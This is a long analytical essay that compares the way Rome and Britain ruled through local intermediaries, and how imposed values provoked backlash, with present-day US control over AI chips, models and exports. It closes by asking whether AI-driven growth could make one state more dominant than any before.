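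The United States is also trying to make other countries want its technology. The American AI Exports Program offers them packages that include chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The U.S. Department of Commerce says it wants the world's AI infrastructure built on "American technology, standards, and values". *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (Axios, 2026) described the rollout as delayed and at times confused. The programme then received 78 applications, and in November 2026 the department picked the first 33 groups of companies. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that these groups get help from American diplomats, faster export reviews and priority referrals for government finance. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns that the government could approve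 deals that companies would have made anyway, and so gain no extra influence.

A week later the United States agreed to let Qatar have up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, two thirds of them for data centres that American companies run. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) lists conditions on physical access to the buildings, remote use of the chips and who the customers are. It lists none on Qatar's politics, although Qatar had abolished elections to its legislature two years earlier. American officials have changed conduct through such conditions, but so far "values" in these deals has mostly meant not helping China. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese companies in 2023 and 2024 to keep its access to American technology.

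### Open models and sovereign AI

Models are much harder to control than chips. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, and its developer cannot then switch it off. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they were months behind the leading closed American ones. A government that fears an American cut-off can therefore use a Chinese model without depending on a Chinese company to keep it running, although its answers may still favour Chinese views.

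Cloud services, in which customers rent computers and software over the internet, are easier to cut off. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

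Many governments now pay for what they call sovereign AI, meaning systems that they or their own companies control. Few of these projects are independent at every level. South Korea is funding domestic companies to build national models, but in 2025 it arranged for the government and Korean companies to get more than 260,000 chips from Nvidia. The same year, Singapore's national AI programme switched the base of its model for South-East Asian languages from Meta's Llama to Qwen, which is made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Qatar's national AI company is due to get up to 100,000 of the American chips in the November deal.

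Other countries cannot yet fully replace American chips with Chinese ones. An American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, fewer than the United States has now promised to Qatar alone. Other estimates were several times higher, but Chinese customers wanted nearly all of the chips. The five countries that the November rule singled out may therefore have to accept American conditions for now, even if the rule makes them more interested in alternatives.

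Switzerland has gone further than most countries towards independence in AI models. In 2025 its public universities released Apertus, an open model with published training data that covers more than 1,000 languages. They trained it in Lugano on thousands of Nvidia chips. If the United States stopped selling chips to Switzerland, the Swiss could keep using Apertus for as long as their computers lasted, but they would struggle to train a much larger successor.

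## How did small imperial administrations govern large populations?

Rome and Britain sent very few officials to govern their provinces. Governing a province takes people in every town and village, so both empires relied on local intermediaries to collect most taxes and settle most disputes. Most subjects experienced imperial rule only as these intermediaries applied it. By contrast, a few officials at the hub of the world's payment network can cut off a foreign bank.

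### Officials per subject

In a 1980 essay on taxes and trade, later collected with Jongman's *Afterword* (2017), the historian Keith Hopkins estimated that about 150 senior administrators governed Rome's provinces in the second century AD. They were all senators or equestrians, the two top ranks of Roman society, and were responsible for 50 to 60 million people. If the empire had 70 million people, as Scheidel and Friesen assume, there was one administrator for about every 470,000.

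The historian Anthony Kirk-Greene, a former colonial officer, called Britain's administrators in Africa the "thin white line". In *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'*, Richens (2009) used staff lists and population records to calculate how many administrators there were relative to the population in 33 British, French and Belgian colonies.

| Territory | Officials in the count | People per official |
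|---|---|---|
| Roman provinces, 2nd century | Senators and equestrians | 350,000–400,000 |
| Southern China, 12th century | Gentry officials outside the capital | 15,000 |
| British India, about 1900 | Indian Civil Service | About 230,000 |
| Niger (French), about 1937 | European administrators | 203,000 |
| Nigeria, about 1937 | European administrators | 56,000 |
| Gold Coast (now Ghana), about 1937 | European administrators | 39,000 |
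| Kenya, about 1937 | European administrators | 19,000 |
| All 33 African colonies, about 1937 | European administrators | 28,000 |

The Indian Civil Service held most of the senior posts in British India. It had roughly a thousand members in 1900, nearly all of them British, though by the 1940s about half were Indian.

These counts are rough. Earlier scholars, including Kirk-Greene, put the Belgian Congo at 35,000 Africans per administrator, but Richens found that they had left out 412 European agents who did much of the work. Including those agents lowers the figure to about 15,000. The rows are also not strictly comparable. The Roman figure omits some 300,000 soldiers, as well as the emperor's slaves and freedmen, many of whom were clerks. The African figures omit European police, doctors and engineers, and all the Africans who worked for the government. But adjusting for such omissions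 is unlikely to close the gap between Rome and China, which had about 25 times as many senior officials for a population of similar size.

### Robinson's theory of collaboration

In 1972 the British historian Ronald Robinson proposed that empires rested on bargains with local collaborators. Most earlier historians had looked for the causes of empire in Europe. According to *Cooperation and Empire*, by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, Robinson thought collaboration helped to create empires, kept them going and eventually ended them.

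The southern Indian state of Hyderabad shows what Britain and a local ruler could each gain from cooperating. When British diplomats arrived at its court in 1779, they had to follow Indo-Persian etiquette, and the ruler, the Nizam, cooperated on condition that Britain supplied troops to use against his Indian rivals. Under a treaty of 1798, he paid for a permanent British force and dismissed his French-trained one, which removed a French foothold. His family kept the throne until 1948 but lost control of Hyderabad's foreign policy.

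Roman town councillors got a different reward, the power to decide who paid their town's tax. Rome set the total each town owed and left the councillors to divide it up, so it didn't have to pay a large staff of tax collectors. Hopkins thought that rich councillors undervalued their own land and shifted the burden to poorer farmers. He admitted that he inferred this mainly from the councillors' position and from similar societies, since little Roman evidence survives.

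Local collaborators could also refuse to help. In 1953 the British governor of Uganda exiled Mutesa II, the king of Buganda, after a dispute over the colony's future. Buganda's parliament refused to choose a replacement, and Britain let the king return in 1955.

Robinson thought colonial rule ended when nationalists won over so many of its collaborators that too few were left to run it. India partly fits this account. In 1920 Mohandas Gandhi asked Indians to leave the government's courts, schools and councils, but most clerks, policemen and soldiers kept working, and British rule survived another 27 years. By 1946 Indian sailors had mutinied and British ministers doubted they could rely on the army and police. But when Britain left in 1947, it was also deep in debt from the Second World War and under pressure from the United States to go. Robinson's theory explains how British rule became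 unworkable better than it explains why Britain left when it did.

Bührer and colleagues also object that Robinson concentrated on elites and divided people too neatly into colonisers and colonised, which leaves out interpreters, traders and others who moved between the two. They prefer "cooperation" to "collaboration", which suggests treason to many readers, particularly in countries that Nazi Germany occupied. But they warn that "cooperation" can make an exploitative relationship sound friendly. When cooperation failed, colonial governments usually tried to enforce it with violence.

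Sending more officials could make an empire harder to govern. Crooks and Parsons, in *Empires, Bureaucracy and the Paradox of Power*, argue that an empire that tried to rule more directly often alienated the local elites it still needed. Similarly, Bührer and colleagues attribute the end of European rule partly to colonial governments that replaced chiefs with bureaucrats and so lost touch with their subjects.

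### Chiefs and customary law

Under indirect rule, a few British officers governed through local rulers and customary law. Frederick Lugard made this an explicit doctrine in Northern Nigeria, where he placed a small British administration above Muslim emirs who already had courts and tax collectors. French and Belgian officials also depended on chiefs, regardless of their official theories. In south-eastern Nigeria, where many communities had no chiefs, the British appointed some. People there called them warrant chiefs, after the warrants that were their only source of authority.

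British officers had instructions to learn local custom and build on it, but few customs were written down, so they had to ask chiefs and elders, who often had something to gain from the answer. One official in the Gold Coast complained that little was known about ancient tradition but that the manufacture of new traditions had become "a rural industry". Richens describes how rivals for land or office supported their claims with competing versions of history. Once British officers had accepted custom as law, it bound them too and frustrated their attempts to let individuals buy and sell land.

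Customary law also hardened the divisions between peoples. In Kenya before colonial rule, many Maasai herders who lost their cattle took refuge with neighbouring farmers, and people could move between Maasai and Kikuyu communities. British officials drew boundaries between the two groups and applied separate customs to each. This effect can be exaggerated, since officials often deliberately left custom unwritten so that courts could adapt it.

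Some of the effects have lasted. In Akwapim, in southern Ghana, Markus Goldstein and Christopher Udry found that farmers without good political connections were more likely to lose land while it lay fallow, so they left it fallow for less time than the soil needed and harvested less. Richens finds that African countries with more colonial administrators per head have grown faster since independence, especially where political authority had been fragmented before colonial rule. He suspects that thin administration left Africans competing harder for land and power. But this is a correlation across about thirty countries, and colonial governments may have sent more officials to places that already had better prospects.

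### Local councils and taxes

The political scientist Mahmood Mamdani called the result of indirect rule "decentralized despotism". In his view, the British assumed that every African society had an all-powerful chief, and removed the checks that had restrained real chiefs. In *African Political Institutions and the Impact of Colonialism* (2022), Bolt, Gardner and colleagues tested this with records of 463 local government areas in eleven British colonies. Most of the records came from surveys that Lord Hailey, a retired Indian Civil Service official, organised in the late 1940s.

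About 48 percent of the local authorities had only a council, 35 percent had a chief and a council, and only 17 percent had a chief alone. Chiefs without councils were mostly in the few places where kings had ruled with little restraint before the British came. Most council members were hereditary title-holders or people the community had chosen, and British officers rarely picked members.

This is strong evidence against the idea that Britain created a despot in every district. It is weaker evidence about the early colonial period, because British governments had added councils to many local authorities in the 1930s and 1940s, shortly before Hailey's surveys. A legally recognised council might also have had little influence over a powerful chief. But Bolt and colleagues find that areas with such councils spent a smaller share of their money on officials' salaries, so at least some councils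 probably did have influence.

Two of these researchers had earlier used Hailey's surveys to study local taxes in Nigeria, the Gold Coast, Nyasaland (now Malawi) and Kenya, which together had just over half of the Africans under British rule. They found that in about 1948, local treasuries in the 189 areas with full records raised an average of 39 old pence per person.

Places that grew cash crops such as cocoa raised 10 or 11 pence more per head than others. After allowing for crops, railways and distance from cities, the structure of local government mattered about as much or more. Areas that set their own budgets raised about 17 pence more than those where a British officer set the budget or helped to set it. Areas with a chief and a council raised about 13 pence more than those with only a council. Areas that set their own budgets also raised more where no centralised state had existed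 before colonial rule, so the difference was not just a legacy of old kingdoms.

Neither result proves that local control raised revenue, because British governments gave more responsibility to authorities that could already afford it. But the differences affected what people got for their taxes. In 1947 the council of North Kavirondo in Kenya spent about 30 percent of its budget on education and 9 percent on administration, while the Mlange authority in Nyasaland spent 47 percent on administration alone.

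### Orders through a chain of agents

A ruler who delegates cannot see most of what distant agents do, and the agents have aims of their own. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. In the early 180s, tenants on an imperial estate in North Africa complained to the emperor Commodus about Allius Maximus, who leased the estate. The emperor's agent was supposed to protect them, but they said he had ignored their petitions for years because he was colluding with Maximus, and had sent soldiers who beat some of them, although they were Roman citizens. Commodus ruled in their favour. He had presumably known nothing about the matter until then, and most villagers had no way of reaching him.

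Small losses at each level compound. Suppose an order passes from an emperor through a governor, a town council, a tax collector and a village headman, and each of the four carries out 80 percent of what he is told. Only about 41 percent (0.8⁴) of the order takes effect in the village. A perfectly obedient governor would raise that only to about 51 percent. The 80 percent is illustrative, and nobody has measured such a figure for any empire.

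Whether agents obeyed an order depended partly on how easily Rome could check. An inscription from Messene in southern Greece, probably from the AD 30s or 40s, appears to record a demand for 100,000 denarii. The town divided this by the total declared value of everyone's property and got a rate of 1.3 percent. The governor could easily tell whether the money had arrived, but he had no comparable way to tell whether the declared values were honest.

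Orders that changed how people treated each other were harder to check and often threatened the intermediaries. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1848, but in the parts of West Africa it conquered later, its officials tolerated slavery and even slave trading because they needed the support of African elites who owned slaves. Richens gives this as evidence that French rule was indirect too.

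### Distance and money

In 1800 a letter from London usually took about half a year to reach Calcutta by sail, so a governor-general could fight a war before anyone in London could forbid it. After 1870 an undersea cable carried messages between Britain and India in hours, and ministers began to interfere more. In 1875 the viceroy, Lord Northbrook, changed India's tariffs without getting London's approval. Lord Salisbury, the minister responsible for India, insisted on seeing important laws in advance, and Northbrook resigned, partly because of such disputes.

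The telegraph let a minister question a viceroy within a day, but it did much less to help the government control what happened in British India's half a million villages. The government's knowledge of who farmed which field still came from village accountants, whom landowners could bribe or bully. Lord Curzon, viceroy from 1899 to 1905, still described his government as "a mighty and miraculous machine for doing nothing". Times Higher Education's *Masters of all they surveyed?* (2000), a review of a book by Kirk-Greene, quotes the remark and concludes that most colonial governments could do little beyond keeping order.

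Low taxes also limited how many officials a government could pay, even when messages travelled faster. Hopkins estimated Rome's tax revenue from the minimum its people could have produced. He assumed that 54 million people each needed the equivalent of 250 kilograms of wheat a year, and added a third for seed. At 3 sesterces per 6.55 kilograms, this minimum output was worth about 8.2 billion sesterces. A 10 percent tax would have raised about 820 million, or 15 sesterces a head.

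The army alone cost more than 400 million sesterces. Hopkins thought the true tax rate was well below 10 percent, because people produced more than they needed for subsistence while revenue was probably not much above 800 million. These figures are all guesses, but they are consistent with one another. Rome could have hired more officials only by raising taxes, and the landowners who collected the taxes had the most to lose from an increase.

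British governments expected African colonies to pay for themselves. Most Africans were poor farmers, while European officials earned salaries set in Europe, so each extra official was very expensive by local standards. A chief cost far less and already spoke the language.

### Allied governments

Robinson applied his theory to countries that Britain influenced without ruling. He thought collaboration made both formal and informal empire work (Attard, 2022, *Informal Empire*). The American-led order needs intermediaries for much the same reason. The United States cannot collect taxes in Germany or pass laws in Japan, so it has to persuade the governments that can.

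Those governments have aims of their own. In 2014 NATO's members agreed to move towards spending 2 percent of their national output on defence. Only three, including the United States, spent that much that year. By 2025 NATO expected every member with armed forces to reach the target. American complaints over the years came before this change, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine probably did more to change European minds.

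Afghanistan was closer to the colonial cases, because its government depended on American money and troops. The United States paid for an Afghan army and police force with about 300,000 people on the payroll. After the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, the former finance minister, Khalid Payenda, said that most of them had never existed and that commanders had kept their pay.

The comparison with colonial chiefs does not fit allies that can refuse. In 2003 a motion to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil narrowly failed in Turkey's parliament, although Washington had offered billions of dollars in aid. Turkey kept its government and its place in NATO. A British governor could dismiss a chief who defied him in a similar way, though this might not work, as Buganda showed. Attard quotes the historian A. G. Hopkins on the idea of an informal American empire. Hopkins thinks historians can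 no longer do without the concept of informal empire, but that "there are limits to what we can do with it".

Allied governments can also enforce what they agree to more fully than chiefs could, because most have professional tax offices, courts and police that reach nearly everyone in the country. When the Netherlands accepted American requests to restrict exports of chipmaking machines to China, its own officials issued the licences and could prosecute a company that broke the rules.

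## When does pressure to adopt foreign values provoke resistance?

Robinson's theory of collaboration explains how an empire loses the intermediaries it depends on better than it explains why ordinary people turn against the empire's values. Backlash is resistance that the pressure itself provokes and that leaves the promoted value weaker than it would have been without the pressure. Pressure to change religion, language or family life has sometimes caused backlash. Many famous revolts fit the definition only partly, because taxes, debts and lost land had already given people reasons to fight.

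### Backlash and ordinary opposition

Suppose 40 percent of people in a country think women should be able to divorce, and the share would reach 50 percent in ten years without outside pressure. If a foreign power campaigns for the right to divorce and the share reaches only 45 percent, the campaign has caused a backlash of 5 points, even though support has grown. If support would have fallen to 30 percent without the campaign but fell only to 35 with it, the campaign would have helped despite the overall decline.

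Angry crowds are poor evidence that pressure has caused a backlash, because they may consist of people who always opposed the change and have only now had a reason to say so in public. As with other effects of empire, the best test is to compare people who faced the pressure with similar people who did not.

### Why pressure can backfire

People often tie their self-respect to the standing of their group. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, argues that they can therefore hear foreign criticism of a custom as contempt for everyone who follows it. Criticism of a particular act is easier to accept because a person can stop the act without admitting to a bad character. Snyder examined ten reports by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and judged that six to eight tried to shame a government. In all ten, the abuses reflected attitudes widespread among the public, so it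 was hard to shame the rulers without also insulting many of their people.

Leaders can also gain from defying outsiders. In 2014 Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, signed a harsh law against homosexuality after the United States threatened sanctions. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming*, a review of a book by the political scientist Rochelle Terman, Keen (2025) repeats the Ugandan journalist Andrew Mwenda's view that Museveni signed because President Obama had threatened him in public. This is hard to confirm because parliament had already passed the bill, which was popular. In CISAC's *State shaming often ineffective*, Terman suggests that some leaders provoke foreign criticism on purpose, as she thinks Vladimir Putin probably did with Russia's law against "gay propaganda".

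Angry people still need organisation to resist, and Snyder expects established religious and elite networks to provide it, because they have followers and can use tradition to argue against the new norm. A church or mosque also has a meeting place, its own money and speakers people trust. A government that closes one risks offending believers who had stayed out of politics.

### Judaea

Rome usually left Jewish religious practice alone. It did not make Jews worship the emperor, and priests at the Temple in Jerusalem offered sacrifices on his behalf instead. The emperor Caligula broke with this policy in about AD 40, when he ordered a statue of himself to be put in the Temple. Crowds protested, the governor of Syria delayed carrying out the order, and Caligula's murder in 41 ended the plan.

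The revolt of 66 began after another governor, Gessius Florus, took money from the Temple treasury and his troops killed protesters. Priests then stopped the emperor's sacrifices. But when rebels seized part of Jerusalem, they also burned the archive of debt records. Rome was not then trying to change what Jews believed, so backlash against foreign values explains this revolt poorly. The Temple mattered more as an institution, with its own funds and priests, and festivals that brought huge crowds to the city.

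The Jewish revolt of 132 is a much better example of resistance to foreign values. The emperor Hadrian planned to build a Roman colony, Aelia Capitolina, on the ruins of Jerusalem, which Rome had destroyed in 70. Cassius Dio says this plan, which included a temple to Jupiter, caused the war. A less reliable Roman source blames a ban on circumcision, but some historians think the ban came later, as a punishment. The rebels no longer had a Temple to organise around, yet they held out for about three years under Simon bar Kokhba. His surviving letters include orders about the Sabbath and palm branches for a festival, so threatened identity seems the best explanation for the revolt.

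### India in 1857

In early 1857 Indian soldiers in the East India Company's Bengal army heard that the grease on their new rifle cartridges contained cow and pig fat. They had to bite the cartridges open, which would have defiled both Hindus and Muslims. In May the army jailed 85 men at Meerut for refusing to use their cartridges. Their comrades mutinied the next day and marched to Delhi, and the revolt spread across much of northern India.

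The rumour was easy to believe because the Company had been changing Indian customs. It had banned sati, the burning of widows on their husbands' funeral pyres, in 1829, protected the inheritance of converts in 1850, and let Hindu widows remarry in 1856. Many soldiers feared that forced conversion to Christianity would be next.

However, those laws applied across British India, while the revolt was confined to parts of it. The Company's armies in Madras and Bombay mostly stayed loyal, and so did Calcutta, where Indian reformers had campaigned for the law on widows. The rebellion was strongest in and around Awadh, a kingdom the Company had annexed in 1856. Many of the rebel soldiers came from there, and its landlords had just lost estates. A rebel proclamation from August 1857 appealed to religion but was mostly about high taxes, poor pay and competition from British goods. The threat to religion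 helped unite the rebels, but the annexation probably did more to determine where they fought.

The revolt made Britain more cautious about social reform. In 1858 Queen Victoria renounced any wish to impose her religious convictions on her Indian subjects. The laws banning sati and allowing widows to remarry stayed in force, though few upper-caste widows remarried. When the government raised the age of consent for girls from ten to twelve in 1891, it again faced large protests.

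### Iran in 1979

The Shah of Iran chose his own reforms, but many Iranians associated them with the United States, which had helped him recover power in 1953. In 1963 he redistributed land and gave women the vote. Ruhollah Khomeini, a senior cleric, denounced him and was soon arrested. A year later Khomeini attacked a law that gave American military personnel immunity from Iranian courts, and the Shah exiled him.

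By 1975 the Shah allowed only one political party, his own. He had less control over the mosques, and in 1978 they helped spread protest. Shia Muslims hold a ceremony forty days after a death, so when troops killed demonstrators, the mourning often became the next demonstration. The sociologist Charles Kurzman warns against treating the mosques as a revolutionary network that had been ready for years. Many senior clerics were cautious, and Khomeini's followers had to win over or push aside some of them during the protests.

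Iran fits all the mechanisms: a threat to religious identity, a leader who gained by defying outsiders, and a religious network. It also had inflation, corruption and a secret police that tortured prisoners. Liberals and communists, many of whom did not want a religious state, marched alongside the clerics.

Some of the promoted values clearly ended up weaker. The new government suspended a law that had restricted polygamy and men's power to divorce, and later required women to cover their hair. Thousands of women protested in March 1979. But women kept the vote, and Khomeini, who had opposed women's suffrage in the early 1960s, now urged them to use it.

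### The "Macaulay mindset"

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, has campaigned since 2025 against the effects of Macaulay's Minute on English education. In a lecture that November, he asked Indians to free themselves from the "mindset of slavery" he said Macaulay had imposed, and to do so by 2035, the Minute's two hundredth anniversary (The Week, *Rid India of Macaulay mindset in next 10 years PM Modi*, 2025). He repeated the message at a temple in Ayodhya (the government magazine New India Samachar, 2025) and again in December. In Lucknow in November 2026, he said that Macaulay had ruined Indian education and produced clerks (the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, 2026).

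The government's actions have been milder. Its 2020 education policy recommends teaching young children in their home language where possible, and *Empowering India's Youth for a Viksit Bharat* (Tiwari, 2026) presents this policy as the answer to Macaulay. But much of the progress Tiwari lists, such as the increase from 723 to 1,213 universities in ten years, has little to do with language. *Modi's 10-Year Mission*, a news report on the lecture, also says that Modi opposes the neglect of Indian languages rather than English itself, by his own account.

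The Indian campaign against Macaulay's legacy is not strictly a backlash, because Britain stopped pressing anything on Indian schools in 1947 and families still compete for places in English-language ones. The best explanation is that leaders still gain from defying an outsider, although Macaulay died in 1859. Supporters such as Kumar and Yadav (2025), in *Macaulay vs Modi*, see the campaign as overdue freedom from colonial ways of thinking. A critic in The Wire calls it a favourite cause of an upper-caste, north Indian elite, and Krishna warns that it oversimplifies a history in which some groups found English liberating.

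Indian governments can also provoke resistance. In 2025 the state of Maharashtra, which Modi's party leads, ordered most primary schools to teach Hindi as a third language. Marathi speakers protested, and the state withdrew the order within three months.

### The ban on German in American schools

None of these cases has a good comparison group, but Fouka (2016), in *Backlash*, found one inside the United States. Anti-German feeling during the First World War led several states to restrict foreign languages in schools. In 1919 Ohio and Indiana banned German from elementary schools, including private ones. The comparison group was neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky, which passed no such law, although Michigan had a similar campaign for one. The Supreme Court struck down such bans in 1923.

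Fouka started with 30,987 American-born men with German parents who lived near these states' borders in 1920, and traced 14,593 of them in later censuses. Some had been young enough to be in school during the ban, and others had already left. She compared the gap between younger and older men in the two states with a ban to the gap in the two without one. This removes any lasting difference between the states and any generational difference that all four shared.

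Men of school age under the ban later gave their children more German names. The average change was like choosing Adelbert instead of Ted. In separate army records, they were about 7 percentage points less likely to volunteer in the Second World War, when only 13 percent of the younger men volunteered. They were also 7 to 9 points more likely to marry other German Americans, but this result is shaky because it appears only after allowing for how many German partners were available.

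With four states, there is a serious risk that the results are coincidental, so Fouka assigned imaginary bans at random to groups of men 10,000 times and checked how often chance alone produced effects as large. It rarely did for names and volunteering, but the result for marriage was less robust. The ban also had no clear effect on volunteering among Italian Americans, who had few schools of their own to lose.

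Fouka attributes this to parents who cared about German culture and taught more of it at home when schools stopped teaching it. The effect on names was larger where Germans were a small minority, because children there would have picked up little German culture from their friends. It was also larger where more people were Lutherans, whose churches had promoted German schooling. When only the father was German, the ban if anything made names slightly less German. Such a law can therefore assimilate some families while pushing others further from the majority culture.

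Other research on language laws has found no backlash. A study described by SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, found that English-only school laws across the United States hardly changed immigrant children's fluency, schooling or later army service on average. This is compatible with the evidence of backlash, because opposite reactions can cancel out in an average and army service includes men who had no choice about serving. In a later talk, Fouka (2023) listed nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia as places where language policies in schools made people more alike. In Catalonia, though, the schools were bringing back a language that the dictator Francisco Franco had suppressed.

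### Criticism from rivals and allies

Terman concludes in Public Seminar that criticism between countries is more effective when it comes from friends, while criticism from rivals is more common and often backfires. Her largest body of evidence comes from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members comment on each other's human rights records and the country under review says which recommendations it accepts.

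Terman and a co-author analysed 41,066 recommendations. Governments accepted 96 percent of the mildest, which mostly offered praise or asked for very little, but only 56 percent of those that demanded a specific change. Friendly governments were gentler with each other. When Tunisia came up for review in 2008, less than three years before Tunisians overthrew their president, more than 50 of the 64 countries that spoke congratulated it on its record.

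When friendly states did criticise, governments were more likely to accept their recommendations. The study measured closeness by how similarly two countries voted at the UN, and controlled for the subject and severity of each recommendation. An increase of one standard deviation in closeness raised the chance of acceptance by about 6 percentage points, and by about 8 for the most demanding recommendations. Countries also accepted more recommendations from states that sold them weapons. The results were less consistent for military allies and aid donors.

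These figures show that pressure from rivals is weaker, not that it does harm, since a government that rejects a rival's advice and carries on as before is not backlashing. Governments can also accept advice without following it. By one count, after about two and a half years they had at least partly carried out 48 percent of the recommendations they accepted, compared with 19 percent of the others, but they may have accepted mainly what they already planned to do.

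Terman's evidence that such pressure does harm comes more from case studies and survey experiments. She argues that Iranian officials came to defend stoning as essential to their religious authenticity because foreigners had condemned it. In her surveys, Americans supported international criticism of human rights abuses unless the United States was the target, and criticism of their own country made them less willing to campaign for those rights.

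Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, found the opposite in experiments about the Paris climate agreement, where criticism from foreign countries made Americans more supportive of complying. The results most likely differ because the United States had joined the agreement, so foreigners were asking it to keep a promise. Snyder also reports evidence that shaming works better when a state has signed a treaty or when local groups are already resisting abuses. Keen adds a case from Sudan, where years of foreign silence made a famine in the late 1980s worse and public exposure eventually helped end it, so a rule of never criticising would also lead to deaths.

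### The dominant power's own ideas

People who resisted an empire often appealed to its own principles. Dadabhai Naoroji, an Indian who sat in the British Parliament in the 1890s, called his book on colonial taxation *Poverty and Un-British Rule in India* (1901). He complained that Britain was breaking the principles it claimed to hold.

The historian Erez Manela describes the same thing on a larger scale in *The Wilsonian Moment* (2007). In 1918 President Woodrow Wilson said that peoples should be governed only by their own consent. He was thinking mainly of Europe, but American propaganda and news agencies carried his speeches around the world. Nationalists in Egypt, India, China and Korea quoted them in petitions to the Paris peace conference.

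Egypt's best-known nationalist, Saad Zaghlul, wanted to put his country's case to the Paris peace conference. Britain deported him to Malta in March 1919, and about 800 Egyptians died in the uprising that followed. In April the United States recognised Britain's protectorate over Egypt. Koreans had also risen against Japan in March, and Chinese students protested in May when the conference let Japan keep former German rights in China. Manela argues that disappointment with the conference turned many nationalists against the Western powers, and some towards communism.

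These movements predated Wilson. The Indian National Congress was more than thirty years old, and Egyptians had revolted against foreign control in the early 1880s. Some critics think Manela gives Wilson too much credit. But Wilson's words gave people who already wanted independence a claim that Western governments found awkward to reject.

From 1945 the United States could no longer control how others used the idea of self-determination. Ho Chi Minh, who had petitioned the Paris Peace Conference in 1919, began Vietnam's 1945 declaration of independence with a line from the American one. The United States later paid for much of France's war against him. In 1960 the UN General Assembly declared, by 89 votes to none, that all peoples had a right to self-determination. Nine countries abstained, including the United States and Britain.

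Former subjects can also turn an imperial value against the country that brought it. Britain introduced Uganda's first written laws against gay sex. Britain has since repealed its own, but Ugandan politicians now defend theirs as African tradition against Western pressure.

### Force and concessions

The evidence suggests backlash is most likely when a rival or distrusted outsider attacks something people consider part of who they are, and when local leaders or religious networks can benefit from resisting. It is less likely when a friend asks a government to keep a promise, or when local people were already demanding the change.

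Rome and Britain contained revolts and kept their territory by combining extreme violence with concessions, which included giving up on changing what people believed. Hadrian's army devastated Judaea, and Rome barred Jews from Jerusalem. Hadrian's successor, Antoninus Pius, then let Jews circumcise their sons again, but not converts. Britain retook northern India with mass executions, then promised not to interfere with religion and raised the proportion of British soldiers in its Indian army to about one in three.

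The Shah also used both force and concessions, but he alternated between them. In September 1978 his soldiers shot dozens of protesters in Tehran. Two months later he said on television that he had heard the voice of the revolution. By then strikes had crippled the oil industry. Many conscripts later deserted, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral.

The Soviet Union had more success in Uzbekistan without giving up its demand. In 1927 the Communist Party began a campaign to make Muslim women remove their veils. In an apparent backlash, men murdered perhaps 2,000 women over the next few years, and many women who had unveiled covered themselves again. But the state closed most mosques and Islamic courts, punished the killers, and put girls in school and women in paid work. By the 1960s few women wore the full veil. The Soviet state had teachers, police and employers in nearly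 every district, which neither Rome nor Britain had in its provinces.

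## Could AI make one state more dominant than any before it?

The United States produced 40 percent of the world's output in 1960, which was still less than all other countries combined. Some researchers think AI could raise one country's share well above half. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other respects large enough for "complete world domination". A state could be AI-dominant without that advantage, since it could be stronger than any coalition and still be unable to make a nuclear-armed rival obey.

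To become more dominant than any before it through economic growth, a state would need a kind of growth nobody has yet seen, and would have to stop others from copying its technology. At the end of 2026, the best AI models that anyone could download were about three months behind the best closed ones.

### Growth that speeds itself up

Tom Davidson made the economic case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI and robots that can do all the mental and physical work people do. Today, a country that gets richer cannot quickly turn its extra output into more workers. With AGI, it could build more chips and robots, which would do more work and produce still more chips and robots. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger.

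In the equation Davidson uses for his charts, a country's output after *t* years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant. The yearly growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so bigger economies grow faster. If k is 0.001, an economy of 25 starts out growing at 2.5 percent a year and an economy of 10 at 1 percent.

| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
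|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 50 | 12.5 | 4 |
| 36 | 250 | 15.6 | 16 |

If both economies had grown at the same steady rate, the ratio would have stayed at 2.5. The equation makes the larger economy infinite in year 40, so it can only describe a period before physical limits slow growth.

The gap between two countries can also widen when they follow the same path at different times. At today's growth of 3 percent a year, a country with an economy 50 percent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If it is still 14 years ahead when output doubles every two years, it is seven doublings ahead and produces 128 times as much. This assumes that growth accelerates and that the two countries neither trade nor copy each other's technology.

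### Trading blocs and foreign suppliers

Countries that trade with each other grow together. If the United States had 25 percent of world output and cut itself off, the countries producing the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest. He thinks AI could lift the United States above half, and that the United States and its allies together already have more than half. But the shares he lists for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to only about 50.5 percent, so losing even Australia would take the bloc below half.

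A leader would also depend on foreign suppliers. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, American firms would have to learn to build the most advanced chipmaking machines themselves. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade cutting every country's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share of world output unchanged. The leader could instead withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. If output were doubling every year, the leader would soon make up the loss.

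This reply is too favorable to the leader, because the losses might not be equal. If a country with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of its output while everyone else lost half, its share would drop to 50 percent.

### Copying

Davidson is least sure about copying. Imitating a technology is easier than inventing it, which is partly why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the late twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Rivals can also hire spies, train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, or buy a robot and take it apart.

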